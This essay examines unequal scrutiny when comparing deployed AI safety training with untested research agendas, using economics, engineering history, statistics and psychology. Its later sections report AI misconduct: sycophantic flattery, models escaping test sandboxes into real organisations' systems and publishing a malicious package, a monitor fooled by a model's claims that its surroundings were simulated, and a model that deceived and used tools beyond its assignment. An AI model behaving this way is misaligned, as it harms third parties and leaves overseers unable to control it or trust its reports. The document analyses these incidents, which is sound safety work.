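# Unequal scrutiny in comparisons of AI safety methods in use with untested research agendas

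## The two errors and where the ideas come from

Developers already apply some AI safety techniques to models that millions of people use, while other techniques exist only as papers, small experiments or plans. Unequal scrutiny means judging the two groups by different standards, and it can favour either one. In a nirvana comparison, a person judges a real option against an ideal one, as if anyone could choose the ideal. In the reverse error, a person dismisses a new line of research because it lacks results, without asking whether the established techniques had such results when developers adopted them. The terms come from economists, engineers and essayists who met both errors in other fields.

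The following invented conversation contains both errors. A grant officer at a foundation and an engineer at an AI company are discussing which safety work to fund. "Your chatbots flatter people, and a persistent user can talk them out of their rules," the officer says. "A system with a mathematical proof of safety would do neither, so you should drop the training you use." The engineer answers that nobody has proved any such thing about a model as large as his company's, and that the work deserves no money until somebody does. The officer is comparing faults that people found in a real product with the properties of a product that exists only as a description. The engineer is demanding a full-scale demonstration from researchers who are still trying to find out whether one is possible, without asking what his own method had achieved at the same stage.

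A method in use is a safety technique that developers apply to AI models the public or companies now rely on. A research agenda is a programme of work towards a technique that nobody has built yet, or that nobody has tested at its intended scale. The officer compared recorded failures, which are faults that somebody detected and made public, with projected performance, which is what the advocates of an untested method expect it to do once it is complete.

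Preference training, in which a model learns from judgements of which outputs are better, is the method in use that comes up most often in these disputes. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good answers. They have it write several responses to the same prompt, and people mark the ones they prefer. According to *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025), the last two steps are to train another model to predict which response people will prefer, and then to use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with a numerical reward, to push the first model towards responses that the second one scores highly. In some versions, an AI model supplies the judgements instead of people. The resulting model tends to give answers its judges liked,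 but the training does not give developers a proof of what it will do on a prompt that nobody tried.

The other side of the comparison consists of four research agendas. Guaranteed Safe AI aims to prove that a system will keep to a formal description of safe behaviour if stated assumptions hold. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of idealised agents.

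### Demsetz against Arrow

The word "nirvana" entered the subject through a dispute over who should pay for inventions. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that a competitive market would spend too little on research. Investors can pass on only part of the risk of research, and inventors capture only part of the value of their information because it is easy to copy. Any price on information also keeps out people who could have used it, even though sharing it with them would cost almost nothing. Arrow concluded that the best allocation would require research to be financed by the government or some other body not guided by profit and loss.

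Harold Demsetz, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied in 1969 with "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint". He was willing to grant that the market falls short of an ideal allocation, but he denied that this showed what anyone should do. He wrote that Arrow's reasoning posed a choice "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". People who reason this way look for gaps between the ideal and the real, and declare the real thing inefficient when they find one. Demsetz recommended comparing real arrangements to see which would cope best with the problem, which he called the comparative institution approach. The analyst may still use the ideal as a yardstick, so long as he applies it to every option. In a 2019 speech, *Alligators in Nirvana*, a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission retold an old illustration of the mistake,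 which goes back to the economist George Stigler. The judge of an opera contest hears the first of two singers, notices some flaws, and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach invited three more specific fallacies, one of which he called "the grass is always greener". Nobody can learn whether government finance would do better than the market by studying only the market, and to assume that it would is, in his phrase, to "call forth perfection by incantation". An AI evaluator might make the same mistake by documenting that a preference-trained model agrees with its users' false beliefs, then recommending a switch to formally verified systems. The finding may be sound, but the recommendation depends on how often the assumptions behind the verification would fail in practice, and the evaluator gathered no facts about that.

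The fallacy of the free lunch is to call an arrangement deficient without counting what it would take to improve it. Arrow had observed that the real economy has no full market in "commodity-options", contracts that deliver goods only if a particular event occurs, and he treated the gap as a source of misallocation. Demsetz answered that running such a market might cost more than it was worth. Similarly, nobody calls mining inefficient just because companies leave some iron ore in the ground. A critic of preference training makes the same mistake by calling it deficient solely because human raters see a tiny share of the answers a model will ever give. More rating takes more expert hours, and a method that checked everything would take computing, time, and researchers who could have done other safety work. Demsetz's point does not settle whether more checking is worthwhile, which depends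 on weighing its benefits against the resources it would use. An undetected fault in a powerful model might do far more damage than a missing insurance contract, and in that case the more expensive check would be justified.

The remaining fallacy, "people could be different", concerns human nature. Arrow criticized private insurance because insured people take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Demsetz replied that no available population stays careful while insured, and that giving the task to the government would not create one, since officials are probably about as averse to risk as their fellow citizens. Similarly, an advocate of a new safety method might correctly fault preference training because human raters get tired, reward confident prose and miss errors in code. But if the new method needs engineers to write a complete and correct description of harm, and managers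 to wait for a proof while competitors release their products, the advocate has assumed better people for the new method than for preference training.

Arrow was less naive than this makes him sound. He wrote that private enterprise underinvests "as compared with an ideal", which fairly describes what he had shown. In his last pages he asked how a government would decide how much to spend and keep its researchers efficient, and he conceded that contracts which pay for costs rather than results lead to abuses. Demsetz had read those pages. He complained that the difficulties never led Arrow to reconsider his verdict on the market, according to *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank. This complaint is more demanding than the story of the unheard singer suggests, and it also applies to AI. Advocates of an agenda can publish a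 frank list of its open problems and still commit the error if nothing on the list changes how they rank the agenda against current training.

Demsetz supported some untried reforms. *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) reproduces a passage in which he accepts the case for abolishing legal monopolies because it is credible that a government can remove them, and because competition, which would take their place, works in fairly predictable ways. He thought that proposals to replace markets with non-market arrangements had not yet met that standard. It is also sensible to ask whether anyone can build a given safety method and predict how it will behave. These questions are harder to answer than Demsetz's were, because he could look at how existing government agencies operated, while someone who compares preference training with an unbuilt method has only estimates for the unbuilt one.

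In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, the philosopher Pattison (2025) places preference training on the comparative side of this divide. Pattison argues that RLHF resembles what political philosophers call non-ideal theory, because developers improve a model through local comparisons, harm reduction and patches to policy without first setting out a full picture of justice. If so, a critic who faults RLHF for missing an ideal is applying a standard that its developers never claimed to use. Demsetz's rule permits this if the critic applies the same standard to the alternative.

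Demsetz did not always keep to the rule himself. In *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013), the legal scholar Daniel Cole called an article that Demsetz had published two years before his reply to Arrow a perfect example of the nirvana approach. The article, *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), compares land that a community holds in common with land in private hands. It describes the problems of common land in detail. Each hunter takes too much game because others bear part of the cost. An agreement to hunt less needs everyone's consent, so a single holdout can block it, and if the community does agree, somebody must enforce the agreement. For private land, Demsetz asked the reader to suppose that titles go to individuals at random. Cole objected that Demsetz counted the costs of reforming common ownership but did not try to estimate the costs of converting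 to private ownership.

The 1967 text supports Cole's point about the cost of conversion, though "perfect example" goes too far. Demsetz did say that private owners would go on harming one another. For example, a landowner's dam lowers the water on the next farm, and factory smoke reaches too many households for them all to bargain with the factory. He argued that most such problems would be cheaper to negotiate under private ownership, because fewer people would need to agree. His comparison therefore included the faults of private ownership but left out the cost of converting to it. Cole adds that Demsetz may still have been right about private property, but that his analysis was too thin to support the claim. A proposal to replace preference training can have the same gap if it describes the new method in operation but leaves out what developers would spend, and what they might break,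 in switching to it.

Cole also describes what happens in a field that never makes the full comparison. People see the market fail and call for the government to step in, then see the government fail and call for the market again. His remedy, which he takes from another legal scholar, Neil Komesar, is to compare the expected costs of the proposed solution with the observed costs of the present failure. Safety researchers would cycle between methods in much the same way if they dropped each one at its first recorded failures and took up whichever had none yet.

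### Paper reactors

Demsetz explained why the inference is invalid, and Hyman Rickover, the officer who led the US Navy's development of nuclear propulsion, had already explained why it is tempting. His *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors* (1953) addressed people who had to make decisions about atomic power without knowing the engineering, and who kept hearing contradictory things from those who did. It began as a journal editorial dated 5 June 1953, though readers often take it for a memo or congressional testimony because a record of congressional hearings reprinted it in 1970. Rickover blamed the confusion on a failure to distinguish "academic" reactors from "practical" ones, and he listed eight features of each. The table pairs them where they match.

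| Academic reactor | Practical reactor |
|---|---|
| Simple | Complicated |
| Small | Large |
| Cheap | Very expensive |
| Light | Heavy |
| Quick to build | Slow to build, because of engineering problems |
| Needs little development; uses mostly off-the-shelf parts | Needs immense development on apparently trivial items, corrosion in particular |
| Under study; nobody is building it | Under construction now |
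| Very flexible in purpose | (no counterpart) |
| (no counterpart) | Behind schedule |

Most of the entries in the left column describe a stage of work more than a type of reactor. A design is cheap and simple while it is a drawing. Once a crew begins to build it, somebody discovers the corrosion, and the design starts to acquire the features in the right column. Rickover also pointed out that mistakes can be erased on paper but remain visible to everyone once a reactor is being built. A decision-maker who uses the table to choose the left column has therefore learned very little about which reactor is better.

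He also noticed that academic designers have more time and more inclination to present their ideas, and that they speak with confidence because they have not yet run into the difficulties. The builders, he wrote, "speak less and worry more". An outsider who compares the two cases by what she is told will hear too much from the designers, even if everyone involved is honest.

Rickover was hardly neutral, since he built practical reactors for a living and called the academic designer a dilettante, and he offered no figures. Better support comes from a comment published with Arrow's paper by Charles Hitch of the Rand Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Hitch wrote that before the Second World War, aircraft companies that wanted a military contract built one to three prototypes with their own money, and the Army flew them against each other. By the time he wrote,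 the companies typically competed with drawings and estimates. He observed that companies tend to be optimistic about performance, cost and delivery at the design stage, sometimes much more than they are later, and that the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic proposals. Some contracts then contained specifications so unrealistic that they caused long delays. This can happen even when every company is honest, because a buyer who picks the most attractive of several uncertain estimates will usually pick one that is too optimistic.

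The change came about because developing a new aircraft or missile had come to cost between half a billion and two billion dollars, too much for a company to stake on a contest and perhaps too much for the government to pay for twice. This reason is awkward for AI safety too, because where a full trial is that expensive, people will have to judge some proposals on paper. Rickover asked only that authors and audiences keep in mind which kind of reactor they were discussing.

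### The reverse error

People can also use Rickover's editorial to dismiss any new idea. Every practical reactor was once an academic one, and a navy that refused to consider designs that existed only on paper would never have had a nuclear submarine. The engineer in the invented conversation dismisses new ideas too readily, and the usual name for this error comes from a blog essay.

An isolated demand for rigour is a standard of proof that a person applies to one side of a comparison and not to the other. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates it in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) by imagining the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow is no longer the one the rancher bought. Later he puts the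 proceeds in a bank and expects the banker to recognise him as the depositor when he comes back. His theory might be true, but if applied to everyone it would abolish his own property as well as the ranchers', and he uses it only when he wants somebody else's cow.

In a second example, closer to disputes about research, Alexander invents a "Science Czar" who reviews studies of the minimum wage. A team finds a benefit at the usual statistical threshold, p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than one time in twenty. The czar asks for p < 0.01. When the team meets that threshold, he objects that the study shows only a correlation. The team then runs a randomised trial across whole countries, and he wonders whether other trials went unpublished. Then somebody reports that six restaurants in Ohio showed a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction,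 and the czar declares the matter closed.

Alexander acknowledges that each of the czar's objections is good. The error is therefore hard to catch, because it shows only when a reader compares the objections with what the czar accepts elsewhere. Alexander's test is whether the person applies the same argument to everything. Alexander exempts the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as severe about everything else.

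"Nobody has shown this on a large model" is likewise a fair remark about most safety agendas. It becomes an isolated demand for rigor if the engineer accepted preference training, or funds other early work in his own company, on evidence no better than the agenda's. Whether he did is a historical fact that one can look up.

Alexander's definition also covers the grant officer. She demands perfection of the method in use and asks nothing of its rival, which is both a nirvana comparison and an isolated demand for rigour. Demsetz tells her to examine the alternative, while Alexander tells her to apply one standard consistently but leaves open which. She could require proof of every method and conclude that nobody should release anything, or she could accept modest evidence from both sides. Either would be consistent, so which standard she should use depends on what she is trying to decide.

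### Three decisions

People who argue about safety methods tend to confuse three questions: which method to rely on now, which research to fund, and whether any current method is adequate. Evidence that is decisive for one question can be nearly useless for another.

A company releasing a model this month can choose only among methods that already exist, which excludes a proof technique that may arrive in some years, however good it will be. In this choice, the recorded failures of preference training count against it only to the extent that another available method, or a combination of methods, has fewer or milder failures. It is also fair to ask for results at full scale, because every available method has to meet the same demand.

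Funding decisions depend on what further work is likely to reveal, and missing results are weak evidence about that. In the paper that Demsetz attacked, Arrow wrote that there is little basis for preferring one line of research to another at the start of an investigation, and that the basis improves as studies come in. He inferred that it is important to have "a wide variety of studies to begin with" and to drop the less promising ones gradually. He also expected private firms to neglect basic research, because its results serve mainly as material for other research. Agent foundations fits that description closely, so a working product is the wrong result for a funder to wait for. The funder can still discount the advocates' forecasts, and the case of Hitch's aircraft companies is a reason to do so.

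Adequacy is a different question because it involves comparing a method with a tolerable level of risk, which doesn't require a rival method. An ideal, or at least a fixed bar, is a legitimate standard here, and recorded failures count in full even if every alternative is worse. The economist Ronald Coase, whom Cole quotes, urged his colleagues to accept that they were choosing between social arrangements "which are all more or less failures". That is good advice about property or research funding, since a society must have some arrangement for each, but a company doesn't have to release a model. Being the best method available is therefore a reason to rely on it if the model is released, but it doesn't settle whether the model should be released.

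A person can answer the three questions differently without contradiction. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the plan of extending RLHF with help from smarter AI systems probably the closest thing to a plausible plan, but concedes in the same passage that RLHF itself will not scale indefinitely. A reader who noticed only one of these claims would take the author for a defender or a critic of preference training, depending on which one it was.

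The officer and the engineer each applied a real fact to the wrong question. Flattery and broken rules are evidence about whether current training is adequate, but the officer used them to pick a replacement. The absence of any proof about a large model is an excellent reason not to rely on proofs this year, but the engineer used it to decide what research to fund.

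## Why methods in use collect failures and untested ones do not

The grant officer in the invented conversation could list the faults of the engineer's chatbots, and she had no such list for the provably safe system. She took that difference for evidence about the two methods. But a failure gets on to a list only if a model fails, somebody notices, and somebody who noticed tells the public. The number of recorded failures to expect is therefore a product of four quantities:

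expected recorded failures = uses × failure rate × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

People comparing methods want to know the failure rate. The number of uses roughly measures exposure, which means how much people have used and attacked a method, and so how many chances its faults have had to show. The other two quantities depend largely on who is looking for failures and what they are willing to publish.

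Suppose a method fails once in a million uses, and people use it a billion times a day. It then fails 1,000 times a day. If people detect one failure in ten and report every one they detect, the public record grows by 100 failures a day. Now suppose a second method fails once in a thousand uses, a thousand times the first method's rate, and a laboratory has tried it 500 times. The chance that all 500 trials go well is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so even if the researchers notice every failure, they will more likely than not report, honestly, that they have never seen the method fail. If they notice only one failure in ten, the chance that they see none rises to about 95%. At a billion uses a day, with the same detection and reporting as the first method, the second would add 100,000 failures to the record daily.

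A reader can calculate a failure rate from a public record by dividing the number of recorded failures by the other three quantities. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the number of uses. The chance of detection is harder to estimate because nobody can count undetected failures, but a company can plant known failures and check how many its monitors find. If a company doubles its chance of detection, it also doubles the number of failures on its record, even though its model is no worse. A careless reader will then rank it below a competitor that makes little effort to find failures.

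The formula simplifies by treating every use as independent, with the same chance of failure. In practice, attackers search for prompts that break a model and share the ones that work, and a bad update can change millions of conversations at once. The formula also gives a rude answer the same weight as a break-in.

### What an empty record can show

Doctors face the same problem when a new treatment has harmed nobody in a small trial. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand (1983) discussed it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a paper on the rule of three. Under this rule, if none of n independent cases ends in failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

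The rule follows from the calculation for the 500 trials. A method with failure rate p has no failures in n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to one in twenty, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

For the laboratory's 500 clean trials, the bound is 0.6%, or six failures in a thousand uses. The true rate in the example, one in a thousand, is well below that, but the clean run is also compatible with a rate 6,000 times that of the method in use. To lower the bound to one in a million, the researchers would need three million trials without a failure. At 500 trials a day, this would take more than sixteen years, while users of the method in use reach three million uses in a little over four minutes.

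With no trials, n is zero and the rule gives no bound, so the data are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100%. This applies to the officer's provably safe system, which nobody has built. She may have other reasons to expect few failures from it, such as a mathematical argument, but the absence of recorded failures does not strengthen them.

The rule also requires that the trials resemble the eventual use and that the testers would recognise a failure if they saw one. OpenAI's tests did not meet the second condition in April 2025.

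### Three records from 2025 and 2026

That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the fault could have appeared in tens of millions of conversations in a single weekend.

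Before release, automated evaluations of the model's behaviour gave generally good results, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy, which nothing in the release process measured. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

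A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. Such trials measure whether people like the answers, and people often like flattery, so the fault could look like an improvement. When a test cannot register a fault, the chance of detecting it stays near zero however many people take part, and the rule of three gives no bound on how often the fault occurs.

Exposure to many users explains how quickly the fault was found, but it did not cause the fault. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a weakness of preference training, and it would count against the method even if only 500 people had seen it. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it had little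 choice about disclosing the fault once users could see the flattery for themselves.

Nobody could see the next failures in that way. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, its competitor Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The models had been playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic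 reached before publishing had not noticed the intrusions.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, reported a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed. Staff came across it while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out, and found no other case as severe. Another company's openness had led Anthropic to add to its own record. The public record of these break-ins went from none to three to four within about two months, although all four had taken place before the review began.

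Anthropic also measured how much detection can vary. In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The company later gave the transcript to a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. These are shares of the actions in one incident, so they don't give the chance of catching the next one, but they suggest that any single figure for detection in the formula is likely to be unreliable.

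The failure rate also varies with the situations it covers. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, averaged over many exercises and several models. But when Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, and an automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise when people use its models. Its audits before release had never included an exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with the lack of a permitted solution, and they did not reveal misbehaviour this severe.

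Even after disclosure, it can be unclear which method a failure counts against. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real. By September it had changed its mind, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their task recklessly. A critic tallying the faults of Claude's training would have had good reason to count the incidents differently in July and September. The tests also ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released models, and the company found that those filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The record is therefore fairer evidence about the training than about the whole product.

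Outside testers can make disclosure more likely, because the developer is no longer the only one who knows about a failure. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another Mythos 5 incident from its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

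GPT-6.1 Astra has a record of failures even though OpenAI never released it to the public. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision the same day. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the task people had authorised and the other whether it reported its own actions truthfully. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) adds that the model used outside tools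 and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission.

This time OpenAI had tests aimed at the fault and acted on the results. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had said that it used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress and that a poor result did not directly block a launch. It promised then to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise. The case counts against OpenAI's training, which produced a deceptive model, and in favour of its testing, which kept that model from the public. News reports gave no failure rates, so an outsider can say that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra on these measures but not by how much.

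A cancelled release from a company with hundreds of millions of users is international news. A small team that abandons a prototype of an untested technique has no reporters asking why, and it may give the failure a paragraph in a later paper or not mention it at all. Besides having fewer uses, research agendas are therefore probably less likely to have their failures disclosed.

### Faults of earlier versions

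Critics also make a method in use seem to have more failures by counting the faults of old versions against the current one. In one online argument about whether today's training would keep very capable AI systems on humanity's side, a critic attacked RLHF, arguing that it teaches models to seek immediate approval. An opponent replied that no leading company still used RLHF in its old, simple form, since companies had added other techniques, including feedback from AI models that judge answers against written principles. The opponent said critics should address the best version in use. The critic agreed that the attack had been too narrow and offered to revise it. A third participant then pointed out that the claim under attack had itself been mostly about RLHF, which would justify the critic's original focus.

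The participants were using one name for several methods. A failure rate applies to a particular version, and rates can differ widely between versions, as Anthropic found when it ran eight of its models through simulations based on the 2026 incidents. The table lists the models roughly from older to newer. A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running a model.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Runs with an attempt to escape the sandbox |
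|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Judging Mythos 5.1 by the record of Mythos 5 would overstate its rate in the first column by a factor of about two and a half, and would be entirely wrong about the second. Old faults still matter, though. Opus 4.7 did moderately well in the first column, and anyone who then assumed that the problem was fading would have been badly surprised by Mythos 5. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order, which depends on details of the test setup.

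An old fault should count against a new version to the extent that its cause is still there, but developers often cannot tell whether it is. For example, Anthropic found that extra training on alignment reduced the biased reasoning behind the incidents, but it never established the root cause. Predicting which faults are likely to persist in future systems is even harder.

Research agendas have old versions too, but these leave fewer traces. An advocate who hears a good objection can revise the proposal the same day, and readers of the new draft may never learn of the flaw.

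### How people weigh the evidence

Psychologists have found several tendencies that could lead even someone who knew all four quantities in the formula to weigh the evidence about tested and untested methods unfairly.

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the penalty deters murder. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Half the students read that the before-and-after study had found deterrence and the neighbouring-states study had not. The other half read the reverse. The quality of the methods therefore could not explain why supporters of the penalty preferred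 the studies that found deterrence.

The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to +8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. Both groups could name real weaknesses in the study they disliked, much as Alexander's Science Czar could. Similarly, an admirer of formal verification might read Anthropic's account of the break-ins as proof that training has failed, while an admirer of current methods might praise the search of 481 million transcripts and find the simulations unrealistic.

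Some of this can be reasonable, because a person with good grounds for a belief should be somewhat suspicious of a study that contradicts it. A physicist who reads that a particle has travelled faster than light, for example, will first suspect the equipment. This defence is weaker when both sides rate the same methods differently and neither has much evidence of its own.

The students also said that reading the mixed evidence had moved them further towards the side they started on. This second finding has held up less well. Arthur Miller, John McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found it when they asked people to describe how their attitudes had changed, but not when they compared attitudes measured before and after. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and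 found no sign that contrary evidence moved people's views in the opposite direction. It is therefore too pessimistic to expect more evidence about safety methods only to harden the two camps.

People also tend to favour what has yet to be tried. *The Preference for Potential* (2012), by Zakary Tormala, Jayson Jia and Michael Norton, asked people to imagine running a professional basketball team and setting a player's salary for his sixth season. Some saw the player's statistics from the five seasons he had played, while others saw the same numbers as a forecast for a newcomer's first five. On average, people offered the newcomer $5.25 million and the experienced player $4.26 million, although the forecast, if anything, deserved less money because it could be wrong. In a test outside the laboratory, more people clicked on Facebook advertisements for a comedian that described him as someone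 who could become the next big thing than on those that described him as someone who already had.

Their explanation is that uncertainty holds people's interest and makes them think harder about the candidate. Whether that helps the candidate depends on what they find, and people favored the candidate with potential when the supporting information was strong. A safety proposal with distinguished backers and serious mathematics could benefit in the same way. But the experiments were about people, who normally improve with practice, whereas an unbuilt safety method may turn out to be impossible.

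*Algorithm Aversion*, by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), comes closest to the situation of a method with a public record. In its five studies, people and a statistical model forecast things such as how well business students would do on their course, or how many air passengers departed from each US state. Participants first saw the results of the model's forecasts, a human's, both or neither. They then chose whether to earn bonuses from the model's next forecasts or from a human's, which in some studies meant their own. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, because they had seen it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The human forecasts contained 15% to 97% more error than the model's, so choosing them cost people money.

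Participants who had watched only the model were in nearly the same position as the grant officer, because they had seen one option's errors and knew little about the other's. The results for people who saw both show that information about the alternative doesn't always fix the problem. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had generally not watched the algorithm make mistakes, so both results can be right, and distrust of algorithms may depend a good deal on having seen them fail. The parallel with AI safety is imperfect, because people are familiar with human forecasters but not with unbuilt safety methods.

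None of these experiments tested AI researchers, who might be less biased because they know more about their subject than the participants did, or more biased if they have spent a career on one approach. Michael Mahoney (1977) did test experts, sending 75 reviewers for a psychology journal versions of a manuscript with the same experimental procedures but different results. The reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with the view they were presumed to hold.

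## The arithmetic of comparing a measured method with a projected one

To compare a measured score with a projected one fairly, an evaluator has to discount each for its unreliability. People often do this informally. A new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably a worse bet than an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews can easily be a fluke. The example comes from *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), in which the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised donors who rank charities by estimated value alone. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate calculated the discount by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average, then 3.66 out of 5. Three five-star reviews therefore gave a beer a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gave it 4.70.

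In statistics, shrinkage means moving an uncertain estimate towards the average of similar cases, and moving it further the less reliable it is.

### Shrinking two estimates

Safety methods don't have review counts, so the discount has to depend on the likely size of the error. In an invented example, protection could be scored from 0, for a method that prevents no serious failures, to 100, for one that prevents all of them. No real method has a single score of this kind.

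Let m be the average true score of similar methods and s their spread, measured as a standard deviation, so that about two thirds of them lie within s of the average. An evaluator estimates that one method scores x, and her estimates have a typical error of e, also a standard deviation. The gap between x and m may be there because the method really differs from the average, or because the estimate is wrong. She decides to keep a fraction k of the gap, so her corrected estimate is m + k(x − m). If errors are unrelated to true scores, the average square of her remaining mistake is

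(1 − k)²s² + k²e²

Here (1 − k)²s² comes from the real differences she throws away, and k²e² from the error she lets through. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to k is zero, which gives (1 − k)s² = ke². So k = s²/(s² + e²), and

corrected estimate = m + [s²/(s² + e²)](x − m)

If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, this is also the average true score of all methods that would receive the estimate x. GiveWell expressed the same result as an average of m and x, weighted by their precision. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked it out at GiveWell's request.

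Suppose similar methods score 40 on average, with a spread of 15. Testers measure a score of 50 for a method in use, with an error of 5, and a research agenda's advocates project a score of 80, with an error of 30.

| | Method in use | Research agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate (x) | 50 | 80 |
| Error (e) | 5 | 30 |
| Fraction of the gap kept (k) | 225/250 = 0.9 | 225/1,125 = 0.2 |
| Corrected estimate | 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 49 | 40 + 0.2 × 40 = 48 |
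| Remaining uncertainty | 4.7 | 13.4 |

The agenda's 30-point lead has become a 1-point deficit. This result doesn't require finding a flaw in the agenda or showing that its advocates exaggerated, because in the formula their projections are as likely to be too low as too high.

A higher projection doesn't necessarily raise the corrected estimate. If the advocates project a perfect 100 but the error grows to 50, the estimate falls to 45. GiveWell made the same point with the example of a stranger who threatens enormous harm unless someone pays him. When the possible error is as large as the claim, a bigger threat deserves less weight than a smaller one.

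### What the same numbers say against dismissal

The table leaves the agenda with about a 47% chance of being the better method, so it is not proof that the agenda deserves no money, though the engineer in the invented conversation might take it that way. The remaining uncertainty in the last row, √[s²e²/(s² + e²)], is nearly three times as large for the agenda as for the method in use. The agenda's true score minus that of the method in use has an average of −1 and a standard deviation of √(4.7² + 13.4²), or about 14.2. The average is small compared with the standard deviation, so the agenda's chance of being better is close to 50%.

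Someone who must choose today should take the method in use and expect a score of 49. If she could learn both true scores first, she would take the higher one, and her expected score would rise by about 5.2 points, to about 54.2. The gain is 14.2 × 0.398 − 1 × 0.47, where 0.398 is the height of the standard bell curve at 1/14.2 and 0.47 is the probability that the agenda is better.

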